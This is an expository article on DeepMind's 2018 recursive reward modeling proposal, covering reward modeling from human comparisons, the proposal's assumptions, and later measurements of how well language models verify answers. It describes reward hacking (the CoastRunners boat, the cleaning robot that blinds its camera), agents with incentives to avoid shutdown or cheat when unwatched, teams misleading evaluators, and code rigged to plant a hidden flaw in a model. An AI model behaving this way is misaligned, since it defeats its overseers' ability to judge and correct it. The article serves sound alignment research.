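# Recursive reward modeling: the 2018 proposal for aligning agents on tasks people cannot judge alone

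## Reward functions, reward models and tasks that are hard to judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the London laboratory DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modeling as a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily judge alone. A person gives feedback on an AI system's behavior, a neural network learns to predict that feedback, and the system is trained to act in ways the network predicts will get good feedback. Systems trained this way on simpler tasks then help the person judge systems that are learning harder ones. The proposal belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, and it addresses a problem that begins with the source of that signal.

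### Agents, policies and rewards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot is the agent, and the office, including its desks, dirt and people, is the environment. At each step the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as driving forward or closing its gripper. It also receives a number called the reward. The robot chooses each action using a rule called its policy. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the robot's observations and actions so far and outputs a probability for each possible next action.

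Training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of rewards over time, which is called the return. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the robot gets 10 points when the office is clean and nothing before that. With γ = 0.9, finishing at step 3 gives a return of 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, and finishing at step 11 gives 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5. The faster policy has the higher return, although the reward function (the rule that assigns the rewards) has no term for speed.

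The designer specifies what counts as success, and the learning algorithm finds a method for achieving it. Sometimes that method is better than any the designer knew. Leike and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favor. But the algorithm is equally free to try methods that the designer would hate.

### Why most tasks come without a score

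Games come with a reward function, such as the score in an Atari game or the result of a Dota 2 or StarCraft II match. Tasks like ordering food, answering emails, writing software and running a business have no built-in reward function. According to Leike and colleagues, the objective in such tasks is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the user, the person the agent is meant to serve.

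A programmer can always pick something measurable and reward that. Amodei and colleagues described how this could go wrong with a robot that cleans an office. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make messes. Bleach use normally tracks the amount of cleaning done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. The bleach example illustrates what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Machine learning researchers use the general term reward hacking for getting more reward than the designer intended by exploiting a flaw in the process that determines it.

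OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

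DeepMind (2020) explained the boat's behavior as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to a distant goal. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if it is "potential-based," meaning that each state has a fixed value and the agent receives only the change in value when it moves between states. Discounting aside, a boat that circles back to its starting point would then receive no net reward for the lap, whereas CoastRunners rewards it again every time.

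Language tasks have the same weakness. Machine translation researchers usually measure accuracy with BLEU, a score based on the word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. Leike and colleagues call such measures poor proxies that yield degenerate solutions when a system optimizes them directly.

The 2022 paper *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* shows that careful design cannot, in general, guarantee a safe proxy. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. Across all stochastic policies (those that choose actions by probability), two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and so useless as a goal. However, useful unhackable pairs do exist for any finite set of policies, and a real training run passes through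 only a limited range of policies.

### Learning a reward model from comparisons

People can often recognize good behavior that they could not put into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward function would have to be computed from its sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would write one. A robot can learn some tasks by copying a human demonstration, but not when it has many joints and a body very different from a person's. A person also cannot score every step, because the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

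One approach is to collect a modest number of human judgments and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then supplies the reward at every step. Reward modeling means learning a reward model from feedback and training a policy by reinforcement learning to score highly on it.

In Christiano and colleagues' version, the user gives feedback by comparing two clips of the agent's behavior, each a second or two long. The user picks the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them. The researchers chose this format because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

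Call the clips a and b, and write r(a) and r(b) for the total reward that the reward model assigns to each. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, now called the Bradley–Terry model, connects these totals to the user's choice:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If the totals are 2 and 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the user prefers a is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 also give about 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The Elo system in chess likewise uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how often one will beat the other.

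In training, the choices are known and the rewards are not, so the formula has to run in reverse. The reward model starts with arbitrary values, and a cross-entropy loss measures how badly it predicted each choice:

loss = −[μ(a) log P(a preferred to b) + μ(b) log P(b preferred to a)]

Here μ records the user's answer as 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, or ½ for each in a tie. In the example above, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the user chose a as predicted. If the user chose b, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the next adjustment to the network raises r(b) and lowers r(a). Training on the whole set of comparisons in this way amounts to what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls logistic regression on reward differences.

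People also misclick. Under the plain formula, one wrong answer on a pair with a reward gap of 10 adds about 10 to the loss, enough to distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the user answers at random. The 73% in the example becomes 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%. No prediction can go above 95%, so no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

The policy and the reward model train at the same time. The policy produces new clips, the user compares some of them, and the reward model is updated on those comparisons. Christiano and colleagues tried this on Atari games and simulated robots, but the formula does not depend on video. For a language model, a and b are two answers to the same prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the Bradley–Terry objective as the most common one for reward models.

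A reward model trained this way predicts people's choices, which is narrower than measuring quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that using the Bradley–Terry model does not imply that human values are a single number. Each label records which option won but not why. If most of the winning answers in a dataset happen to be detailed or polite, the reward model may favor detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeler may also reward a wrong answer for its confidence. Pooling many people's comparisons does not remove these problems. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the pooled score depends on how the comparisons were sampled and combined, and does not recover a neutral "human preference".

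So a reward model is also a proxy, and an agent can exploit it as the boat exploited the targets. Its advantage over a handwritten score is that the user can correct it with more comparisons, without working out the right formula, as long as the user judges those comparisons correctly.

### The agent alignment problem

Leike and colleagues propose reward modeling as a way to solve what they call the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Their formal statement of the problem keeps the agent, its actions and its observations, but replaces the environment's reward with some channel through which the user communicates intentions. They deliberately leave the channel unspecified, since the user could give demonstrations, scores, comparisons or an explicit objective. A solution is a policy whose behavior accords with what the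 user intends, so the environment alone does not determine the right answer. For example, two people with identical offices may want different things done with the papers on the floor.

This version of the problem involves one agent and one user. Leike and colleagues set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh different people's preferences, though they acknowledge that these matter. They expect the problem to get harder as tasks become more complex, as agents gain more ways to act (there are more with a web browser than with a single robot arm) and as more can go wrong (an agent can do more damage cleaning a room than choosing music). Greater capability could make the problem harder or easier, because a more capable agent is more likely to do something surprising but also better at avoiding unsafe situations.

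Leike and colleagues trace the discussion of these problems back to the three laws of robotics in a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov, and they credit Dewey (2011) with the first formal treatment. Of the earlier works they cite, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* matters most here because it turned a largely philosophical worry into problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. It listed five: harmful side effects, reward hacking, dangerous exploration, situations that differ from those in training, and scalable oversight.

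Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the case where the designer has a sound way to evaluate behavior but cannot use it often. The objective for the office robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would catch mistakes, but only occasionally. One remedy that Amodei and colleagues suggested, which is close to reward modeling, was to reveal the true reward on a small share of episodes and train a model to predict it on the rest.

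The term "scalable oversight" has since come to cover a harder case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the 2016 definition with one that Bowman and colleagues gave in 2022, which concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A person with enough time can judge the work under the 2016 definition, but extra time may not help under the later one. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both difficulties: frequent evaluation is expensive, and some of what people have to evaluate is complex, such as book summaries and complicated code. In this broad sense, scalable oversight means supervising a system on tasks whose results are too long, expensive or difficult for people to check directly. It is still mostly a research subject. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using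 such protocols in production, although companies do not document everything they do.

### When the user cannot tell which output is better

Reward modeling needs a user who can judge which of two results is better. Leike and colleagues list domains where an unaided person would struggle to do this. Machine code is too technical, and a corporate network or a folded protein is too complex. The internal activations of a neural network contain too many numbers to take in. The effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem may not show for a long time.

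Suppose program a is correct, program b has a hidden fault, and the user has no time to test either. If the user guesses, the labels for many such pairs split evenly. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when r(a) equals r(b), so the policy gets no more reward for correct programs than for faulty ones.

A user who cannot find the fault in b will probably judge by what is visible, which is worse than guessing because b may have the tidier comments. If users pick the tidy, faulty program 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores it one point higher, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write tidy comments without removing the faults. Collecting more comparisons of this kind would only estimate the wrong preference more precisely.

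An expert who spent a week on one pair might reverse its label, but training takes hundreds or thousands of labels, and some tasks may have no expert to ask. Better labels would require a user who can notice more about what they are judging, so Leike and colleagues considered who, or what, could help.

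## The 2018 proposal and its two assumptions

Leike and colleagues begin with basic reward modeling, where one person judges one agent without help. The recursive version repeats this procedure, so it depends on a single round working. Leike said in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, that if one round fails, nobody can hope to build a tree of them.

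Leike had written his doctorate on the theory of idealized reinforcement learning agents, and by 2019 he led DeepMind's agent alignment team. His co-authors were David Krueger, who worked on the paper as an intern, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg. They proposed a research direction and warned readers not to mistake it for a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

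### Separating the goal from the method

In the proposal, the user's feedback trains only the reward model, and the policy learns from the reward model's scores. Both are trained at the same time, as in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, because an improving policy reaches situations that the early feedback did not cover. If the user stopped giving feedback, the agent could keep exploiting any errors left in the reward model.

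Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike gave the example of a backflip. He cannot do one, but he can watch a video of a simulated robot and tell whether it did one. His feedback conveys the goal, and the agent learns the movements through reinforcement learning.

The split lets a developer swap in a better learning algorithm without teaching the goal again. It also helps diagnose failures. If the robot falls on its back and the reward model scores the fall highly, the robot has learned the wrong goal. If the score is low, the goal is fine and the policy needs more training.

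With reward modeling, the user also avoids the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which past actions led to an outcome. The winner of a long Go game may not know which moves won it. Some kinds of feedback require this knowledge. A person giving demonstrations has to play good moves, and a person rating each move against the alternatives has to know where the alternatives lead. Agents that learn from such feedback seldom get far beyond their teachers. A user of reward modeling can instead judge the finished game and let the algorithm work out which moves helped. People rating AlphaGo's famous move when it was played would probably have marked it down, but a reward for winning allowed the program to play it. A user who has a hunch about good moves can still pass it on through small extra rewards.

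What the user sees determines how much of the work shifts to the agent. The short clips in the 2017 experiments are long enough to show part of a backflip, but in a slow game like Go, a person shown so little would have to predict how the game was likely to go.

### Scalable, economical and pragmatic

Leike and colleagues wanted a solution to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. They regarded a technique as a stopgap unless it was scalable, meaning that it keeps working for agents that outperform people in a wide range of domains. They also wanted it to add no cost and lose no performance compared with other ways of training agents, because otherwise developers would have a reason to build unaligned ones.

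They called the technique pragmatic, meaning that it need not solve every safety problem. They pointed out that physicists have not unified gravity with the other forces but know enough to fly to the moon. They considered complete trust in an AI system impossible and unnecessary, and aimed only for confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones. A new agent could meet this relative standard and still do more harm than its predecessor if its abilities had grown faster than its alignment had improved.

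### Why a suitable reward function must exist

The proposal is more ambitious than this standard suggests. Leike and colleagues hoped that one correct reward function would remove a family of faults they call design specification problems, in which the agent has an incentive that the user did not intend. For example, it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, to cheat when nobody is watching, or to create other agents that help it.

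A short existence proof supports this hope. A history is the record of everything the agent has done and observed. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends, and suppose that H is not empty. Define a reward function r that checks the history every few steps and gives a reward of 1 if it is in H and 0 otherwise. A policy that maximizes this reward keeps its history in H with probability 1. Strictly, the proof must also assume that some policy can stay in H whatever chance events occur. So at least one reward function produces aligned behavior.

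The proof works because r already specifies which histories are aligned. To write r down, someone would have to sort every possible history into aligned and unaligned. With ten possible actions per step, a 100-step task has 10¹⁰⁰ action sequences, and a user might label a few thousand. The function r also depends on the whole history, whereas a reward model trained on two-second clips scores only a moment at a time.

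Leike and colleagues acknowledge that practical questions remain. A network of realistic size may be unable to represent r, or may need too much feedback to learn it. It may also generalize wrongly to histories that nobody labeled. Even with the right reward model, the trained agent may not come close enough to the best policy. The proof therefore shows only that some reward function can express aligned behavior, not that the function can be learned.

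### Can a reward model learn what the user intends?

The paper's first assumption is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Leike and colleagues observe that most people learn what others want, even though this involves many vague concepts. Neural networks have also learned vague concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labeled examples. Some intentions may have no crisp definition, in which case examples may be the only way to convey them.

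The comparison with cats and dogs omits the effect of training an agent with the reward model. Training pushes the agent toward whatever scores highest, so rare mistakes can matter more than average accuracy. Suppose a reward model grades 99% of behaviors correctly and overrates the remaining 1%. An agent that finds the overrated behaviors will keep repeating them. Leike and colleagues mention that neural networks are easy to fool with specially altered inputs and do badly in unfamiliar situations. They consider these weaknesses relevant to the assumption but not contrary to it. Whether that is right depends on how accurate "sufficiently high" is, and they set no threshold.

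Leike reviewed the later evidence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay he wrote while working at OpenAI. He recalled initially thinking it reasonably likely that learning from human preferences would not really work. Results with language models reassured him most. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3, on about 50,000 human comparisons, which improved people's ratings as much as making the model over 100 times larger would have. Leike also argued that language models start with detailed knowledge of human values, which an agent trained from scratch on games would lack.

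*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for staff at the AI company Anthropic, described most large language models of its time as "pretty well aligned" despite some issues. Leike was more guarded in the Transformer article *No, alignment isn't solved*, saying researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models were not really superhuman yet. Most of the favorable evidence comes from tasks where people could tell good answers from bad ones, so it supports the assumption only for cases where the labels are good.

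### Is judging a result easier than producing it?

Assumption 2 is that for many tasks worth solving, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." Leike and colleagues say "easier" can mean requiring less labor, less effort, or fewer insights, or being less difficult in the formal sense used in computer science. They also cite computer science to support the assumption. If it holds, a user can train an agent to do things the user cannot.

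Checking work can be easier than doing it and still be too hard for a user alone. If a program takes a team 100 years to write and 10 years to check, the assumption holds, but no user can label enough examples to train an agent. The purpose of the recursive version is to help users with the checking on tasks like that.

Leike and colleagues give tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, as an exception. Suppose an agent is asked whether 8,051 is prime and answers no. The user can judge that answer only by doing the task themselves. Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation as well. If the agent adds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the user can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers.

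Some answers are harder to explain. No single multiplication can show that a large number is prime, for example, though mathematicians have fast statistical tests for it. Leike argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that an agent could explain how such a test works and that people could accept the result as evidence. He conceded that a model might also have a reliable "intuition" for which it could offer no evidence. If the model wrote a program that relied on that intuition, he would throw the program away, even though it might be correct. People might then have to use slower programs or do the work themselves, which he accepted could be a substantial disadvantage.

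Many familiar tasks fit the assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Leike's examples include spectator sports, smartphones, employees' work and academic papers. He estimates that a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. Even so, review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

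That figure is less impressive than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them (¼ × ¼ + ¾ × ¾). Agreement also does not show that the committees were right. Examples from sport and commerce are biased toward the assumption, because people tend to hold contests in things that spectators can judge and to buy things that customers can judge. Leike himself mentions nutritional supplements, which buyers cannot test without laboratory equipment. Many supplements lack the benefits or the ingredients that their makers claim.

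In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the researcher John Wentworth treats this question as the main difference between his views and those of Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 preference experiments. Wentworth says Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy in some sense, not just easier than finding them. If Christiano is right, people can delegate almost any kind of work to AI systems or to one another.

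Computer science offers a general argument against the view that checking is always easier than producing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since it can just print one word. But no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Puzzles like sudoku do not show that checking is easier in general, because they belong to a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy it is to check a solution.

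The halting problem does not refute Assumption 2, because the assumption covers only "many" tasks. A user can also reject any program that does not obviously halt and ask for a simpler one, much as Leike would throw away the program that relied on an unexplained intuition. But this works only if the user notices that something is unclear, and a program built to deceive may look simple. Leike gives the example of training code whose author secretly controls the supposedly random numbers it uses, which is enough to plant a hidden flaw in the resulting model. A reviewer who does not know the trick will miss it. Leike wrote that if the reviewer is afraid to run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

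In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argued that an AI assistant could help people check code. People are not good at finding all the bugs themselves, but they can more easily tell whether a possible bug is real once a second language model points it out. This argument is weaker for establishing that no bugs remain, because when the second model reports none, the user cannot easily tell whether the code is sound or the model missed something.

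### Measurements in language models

Since 2025, researchers have compared how well language models judge answers with how well they produce them. These studies bear on Assumption 2 only indirectly, because the assumption is about a human user. They are more relevant to the recursive version, in which trained agents help with the judging.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, warn that researchers use the same name for different gaps between producing an answer and judging one. Recognizing a fact may be easier than recalling it, checking a computation may be easier than doing it, and recognizing good prose may be easier than writing it. They studied facts because they could measure the answers objectively and trace them to training data. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when they asked it for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013.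 When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Part of this gap comes from the form of the question, since random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the correct basketball score.

To find out where the gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues trained eight smaller models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize each fact before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, so for facts its size depends heavily on how much the model has seen. The researchers then retrained the models on changed versions of the facts. The models gave the new answers when asked but still accepted the old ones, which would make them unreliable judges of outdated work.

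Checking facts is a mild test, since a user can often look them up. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematical proofs, where one bad step ruins the result. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from three leading models, had experts mark all 1,860 steps, and asked 29 models to find the errors. One of the three, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Yet when it judged whole solutions, it scored 78%, averaging its accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions. GPT-5 scored 90% on the same measure, where guessing would score 50%.

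Weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. The two summary scores for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. This kind of failure would be especially harmful in training, because a reward model trained on such verdicts would hardly distinguish a sound proof from a flawed one.

In the same study, the expert marking took more than 500 hours, or over 2.5 hours per solution, including several rounds of review, even though the experts had the official solutions to compare against and most had advanced degrees in mathematics. Checking may still have been easier for them than solving the problems. But at that rate 1,000 labels would take more than 2,500 hours, so Assumption 2 could hold and the feedback could still require more expert time than a user has available.

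An AI assistant could do some of this marking if it can judge work it could not produce. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), several studies have found that a model's skill at checking answers to a problem correlates with its ability to solve it. If so, assistants will tend to be least reliable on the hardest problems, where users most need help. But *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by at most a constant factor. A model that starts with almost no chance of solving a problem can therefore learn to judge solutions well and still have almost no chance of solving it.

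### When the user's own judgment is unreliable

All of these measurements rely on a known right answer, which some tasks lack. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike named moral philosophy as a poor fit for recursive reward modeling. He said he could judge whether an agent's book on the subject was novel, interesting and intuitively sensible. But moral progress might require him to change his own values, and he did not know how to tell whether a change was in the right direction.

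In the 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues deliberately avoid the questions of whose preferences count, how to combine them, and when an agent should disobey. They maintain that their approach suits any ethical theory, set of preferences or legal framework, as long as users can give enough feedback. This treats the user's preferences as settled, even if the reward model has yet to learn them.

Wei Dai, a member of the discussion forum LessWrong, challenged that starting point in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a post that announced the paper. Engineers do not assume that an AI system will behave well in situations far from its training, and Dai saw no reason to assume that people would. Human judgment has proved reliable only in a narrow range of circumstances. A very intelligent agent pursuing reward might change the user's surroundings so much that the user's judgment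 would no longer work. Dai asked whether the DeepMind team considered this problem part of its research.

Leike replied that the problem was obviously important. He wrote that people who give feedback have to notice when their judgment is unreliable, and then ask for help or defer to some other process. His team was thinking about the problem, but he considered it outside the paper's scope. He and his co-authors studied one agent and one user because they considered this case the hardest technical part of alignment.

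Dai did not accept this division, because a single user can be unsafe too. He asked readers to imagine a user that is itself an AI system, with sensible preferences about a small range of situations. Outside that range, its preferences are a mix of "I don't know" and random guesses. A second agent tries to satisfy these preferences and ends up in situations far outside that range. By a simple definition, the second agent is aligned, because it does what the user's preferences favor. Dai expected many people to find that unacceptable.

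He suggested a more modest defense of the paper, which was that researchers did not yet know how to align an agent even with a user they assumed to be safe, and that solving this easier problem might give them tools for the full one. But he wanted them to state clearly what would remain unsolved. Dai's example also shows a gap in Assumption 1, because a reward model could predict this user's feedback perfectly and still train the agent to act on random guesses.

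## How agents trained on simpler tasks help to judge harder ones

Leike said in his reply to Dai that people who give feedback should ask for help when they cannot rely on their own judgment. In recursive reward modeling, this help comes from agents the user has already trained on simpler tasks.

### The procedure step by step

Leike and colleagues number the agents A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. The user trains A₁ by basic reward modeling, giving feedback without help. The user trains each later agent, Aₖ, in the same way, except that the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps the user evaluate what Aₖ produces before the user gives feedback.

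The assistant agent helps with evaluation rather than doing a smaller version of the main task. If A₃ writes programs, for example, A₂ looks for faults in them, and A₁ helps the user tell whether the faults A₂ reports are real. Taken literally, this means that every agent in the sequence except the last is some kind of checker.

In recursive reward modeling, the user divides up only the evaluation, and the main agent can reach its answer by any method. A reader who commented on Vika's announcement of the paper supposed that an agent would divide the task itself, for example by splitting 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 and handing out the pieces. Leike replied that this sounded like a different method, which imitates an expert's reasoning.

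An assistant can supply background information, summarize large amounts of data, interpret the internal workings of the agent being evaluated or solve a sub-problem the user has split off. Which of these is useful depends on why the user is struggling to judge the work. A summary may be enough for a corporate network that is too big to inspect, but a user looking at a neural network's activations needs them interpreted.

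In each of these cases, the user reads the assistant's report, can disagree with it, and makes the final judgment, so the assistant does not set the reward. As in basic reward modeling, the user needs to judge only a sample of the new agent's work.

As the sequence gets longer, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and gives coarser feedback. Leike and colleagues expect users to leave more of the details to automated systems once they trust those systems. The method therefore depends on when users decide to trust each system. A user who trusts A₁ too early will misjudge A₂, and then have a worse assistant for judging A₃.

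The method is easiest to describe as training the agents one after another, but Leike and colleagues thought it might make more sense in practice to train them all together. An assistant that has learned to find faults in programs written by people may miss unfamiliar faults in programs written by another agent. Joint training would let it practice on the work it has to assess. The agents could also share network parameters, or be copies of one agent that play opposing roles in a game. However, an assistant that is a copy of the agent it checks may have the same blind spots.

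### Evaluating a fantasy novel

The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. At 250 words a minute, a person needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to read a 100,000-word novel. Comparing 1,000 pairs of novels would take more than 13,000 hours of reading, or over six years of full-time work.

The user therefore starts by training assistants to handle parts of the evaluation. These assistants summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. In this first round, the user labels the assistants' work. For example, the user picks the better of two plot summaries of the same book, and a reward model for summaries learns from these choices.

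In the second round, the writing agent produces novels and the assistants report on them. The user compares two novels at a time, using the reports and any passages they choose to read. From these comparisons, a separate reward model learns to predict which novel the user will prefer, and the writing agent trains on its scores. If the reports on each novel run to 1,000 words, the user can read the reports for 1,000 comparisons in about 133 hours.

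Leike and colleagues call each of the assistants' tasks strictly simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less text. They add that most educated people could do these tasks. This is a good argument that the tasks are easier to perform, but in the first round the user must also judge how well an assistant performed them. For example, the user has to know the book to tell whether a plot summary is faithful.

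The user could train the summarizer on published novels they have already read. But the summarizer might then do badly on the agent's novels, which may have flaws that are rare in published ones. The user could instead add a lower level, with an agent that summarizes single chapters. A chapter is short enough for the user to read and compare with its summary, and the chapter summaries would then help the user judge a summary of the whole book.

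The paper's second example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper about them. Another agent checks whether the experiments were performed correctly, whether the research paper reports the results accurately, and whether it is clear, interesting and new. Human peer reviewers do much of this, but they mostly see only the finished paper. To check the experiments, the reviewing agent would probably also need the code and raw data.

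"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also compares the method to a company. Each manager evaluates only the people who report to them, with help from other teams, and raises or lowers their salaries accordingly. Higher managers evaluate those managers by their teams' performance, and so on up to the chief executive. The user takes part at every level, teaching employees to do their jobs, teaching managers to evaluate, and instructing the chief executive. If every employee is very competent, the company can solve problems that no single person could solve or even evaluate quickly.

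The comparison is inexact because a company also divides up the work itself, while recursive reward modeling needs to divide only the evaluation. It also assumes that every employee is competent without assuming that they are honest. A team can mislead its manager by making its results look better than they are, and being more competent would help it do so.

### Dividing the evaluation without gaps

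The user has to decide what the assistants should check. Leike and colleagues say that these checks must together cover everything that matters about the result. If the user leaves out an aspect, the new agent may optimize it in an arbitrary direction, usually one the user does not want.

Suppose the user assigns assistants to evaluate a novel's plot, grammar, characters and prose, but not its originality. The writing agent could copy a published novel and change the names. A copy of a successful novel would probably score well on the other four aspects, so training would favor plagiarism.

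Some parts of an evaluation also require reading more of the text than others. A user can give feedback on spelling, fluency and tone one paragraph at a time, but Leike and colleagues note that this does not work for plot and character development. If a character dies in one chapter and is alive in the next, an evaluation that checks each chapter separately will miss the contradiction.

The paper suggests using recursive reward modeling to find such gaps. One agent, A₂, proposes a way to divide up the evaluation, and another, A₁, names aspects that the proposal omits. In the example, A₁ might say that nobody is checking for plagiarism. As with an assistant that looks for bugs, the user could probably confirm an omission that A₁ names, but could not be sure that no others remain.

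Leike and colleagues also mention basing the feedback on what happens later in the real world. If readers recognize a plagiarized novel after publication, the user learns that the evaluation lacked a check. A publisher may be able to accept finding out this way. But when a new gene is introduced into an ecosystem, one of the paper's examples of a task that is hard to judge, the evidence could come too late to reverse the damage.

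### Proposals, objections and quantifiers

Leike and colleagues explain what the extra levels add with an analogy to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They took the analogy from the 2018 proposal for debate, a method in which two models argue opposing sides before a human judge.

In basic reward modeling, an agent proposes a behavior x and the user evaluates it. Assume for simplicity that the user either accepts or rejects x, and write φ(x) for "the user accepts x". The agent's task is then to make this statement true:

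∃x. φ(x)

The symbol ∃ stands for "there is", so the statement means that there is some behavior the user accepts. The agent has to find such a behavior, and the user only has to check it.

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. Suppose roads connect some pairs of 15 towns, and someone wants a round trip that visits every town exactly once. To check a proposed trip, a person confirms that it includes every town and that each of its 15 legs follows a real road. Finding a trip by trying every order of towns could mean going through 14!/2 = 43,589,145,600 candidates, counting a trip and its reverse as one. At one candidate per second, this would take nearly 1,400 years. A sixteenth town adds one leg to the check but multiplies the number of candidates by 15.

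Cleverer methods skip most of the candidates, but every known algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most experts believe that P and NP differ. Leike and colleagues take this as support for Assumption 2, that evaluating a result is often easier than producing it.

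With an assistant agent, the statement gains a second symbol. Leike gave an example in the comments on Vika's post. One agent proposes a plan x, and the assistant names the plan's largest weakness y. The user decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, and then passes or fails the plan. The planning agent wins if the plan passes, and the assistant wins if it fails. The planning agent therefore tries to make this statement true, where ∀ means "for every":

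∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

There is a plan that survives any weakness the assistant names. Suppose the plan is for moving a hospital to a new building. A user working alone would have to think of everything that could go wrong, from ventilators without power to ambulances sent to the old address. With the assistant's help, the user only has to consider one objection. If it is the most serious one and the plan survives it, it would survive the others too.

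A third agent could defend the plan against the objection with a reply z, which gives ∃x ∀y ∃z. φ(x, y, z). A chess player follows the same pattern when looking for a move that allows a good reply to anything the opponent does. Each further level of recursion adds an alternation between "there is" and "for every". Leike and colleagues note that nearly every formal statement mathematicians care about can be written with a finite number of alternations, and they infer that recursive reward modeling might cover a very general range of tasks.

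That inference is weaker than the one about P and NP, which assumes that x is short enough for the user to check in polynomial time. Mathematical statements often concern infinitely many numbers, most of them too long for anyone to write down. Agents and a user may therefore be unable to solve a problem even if it can be expressed with a few alternating symbols.

The forum post *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, whose title refers to an idealized relative of the method, takes the analogy further. It treats the user as a polynomial-time program that can consult the model, and assumes that training produces an optimal model. Its author had already proved that such a user could train a model to solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The post extends the result to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

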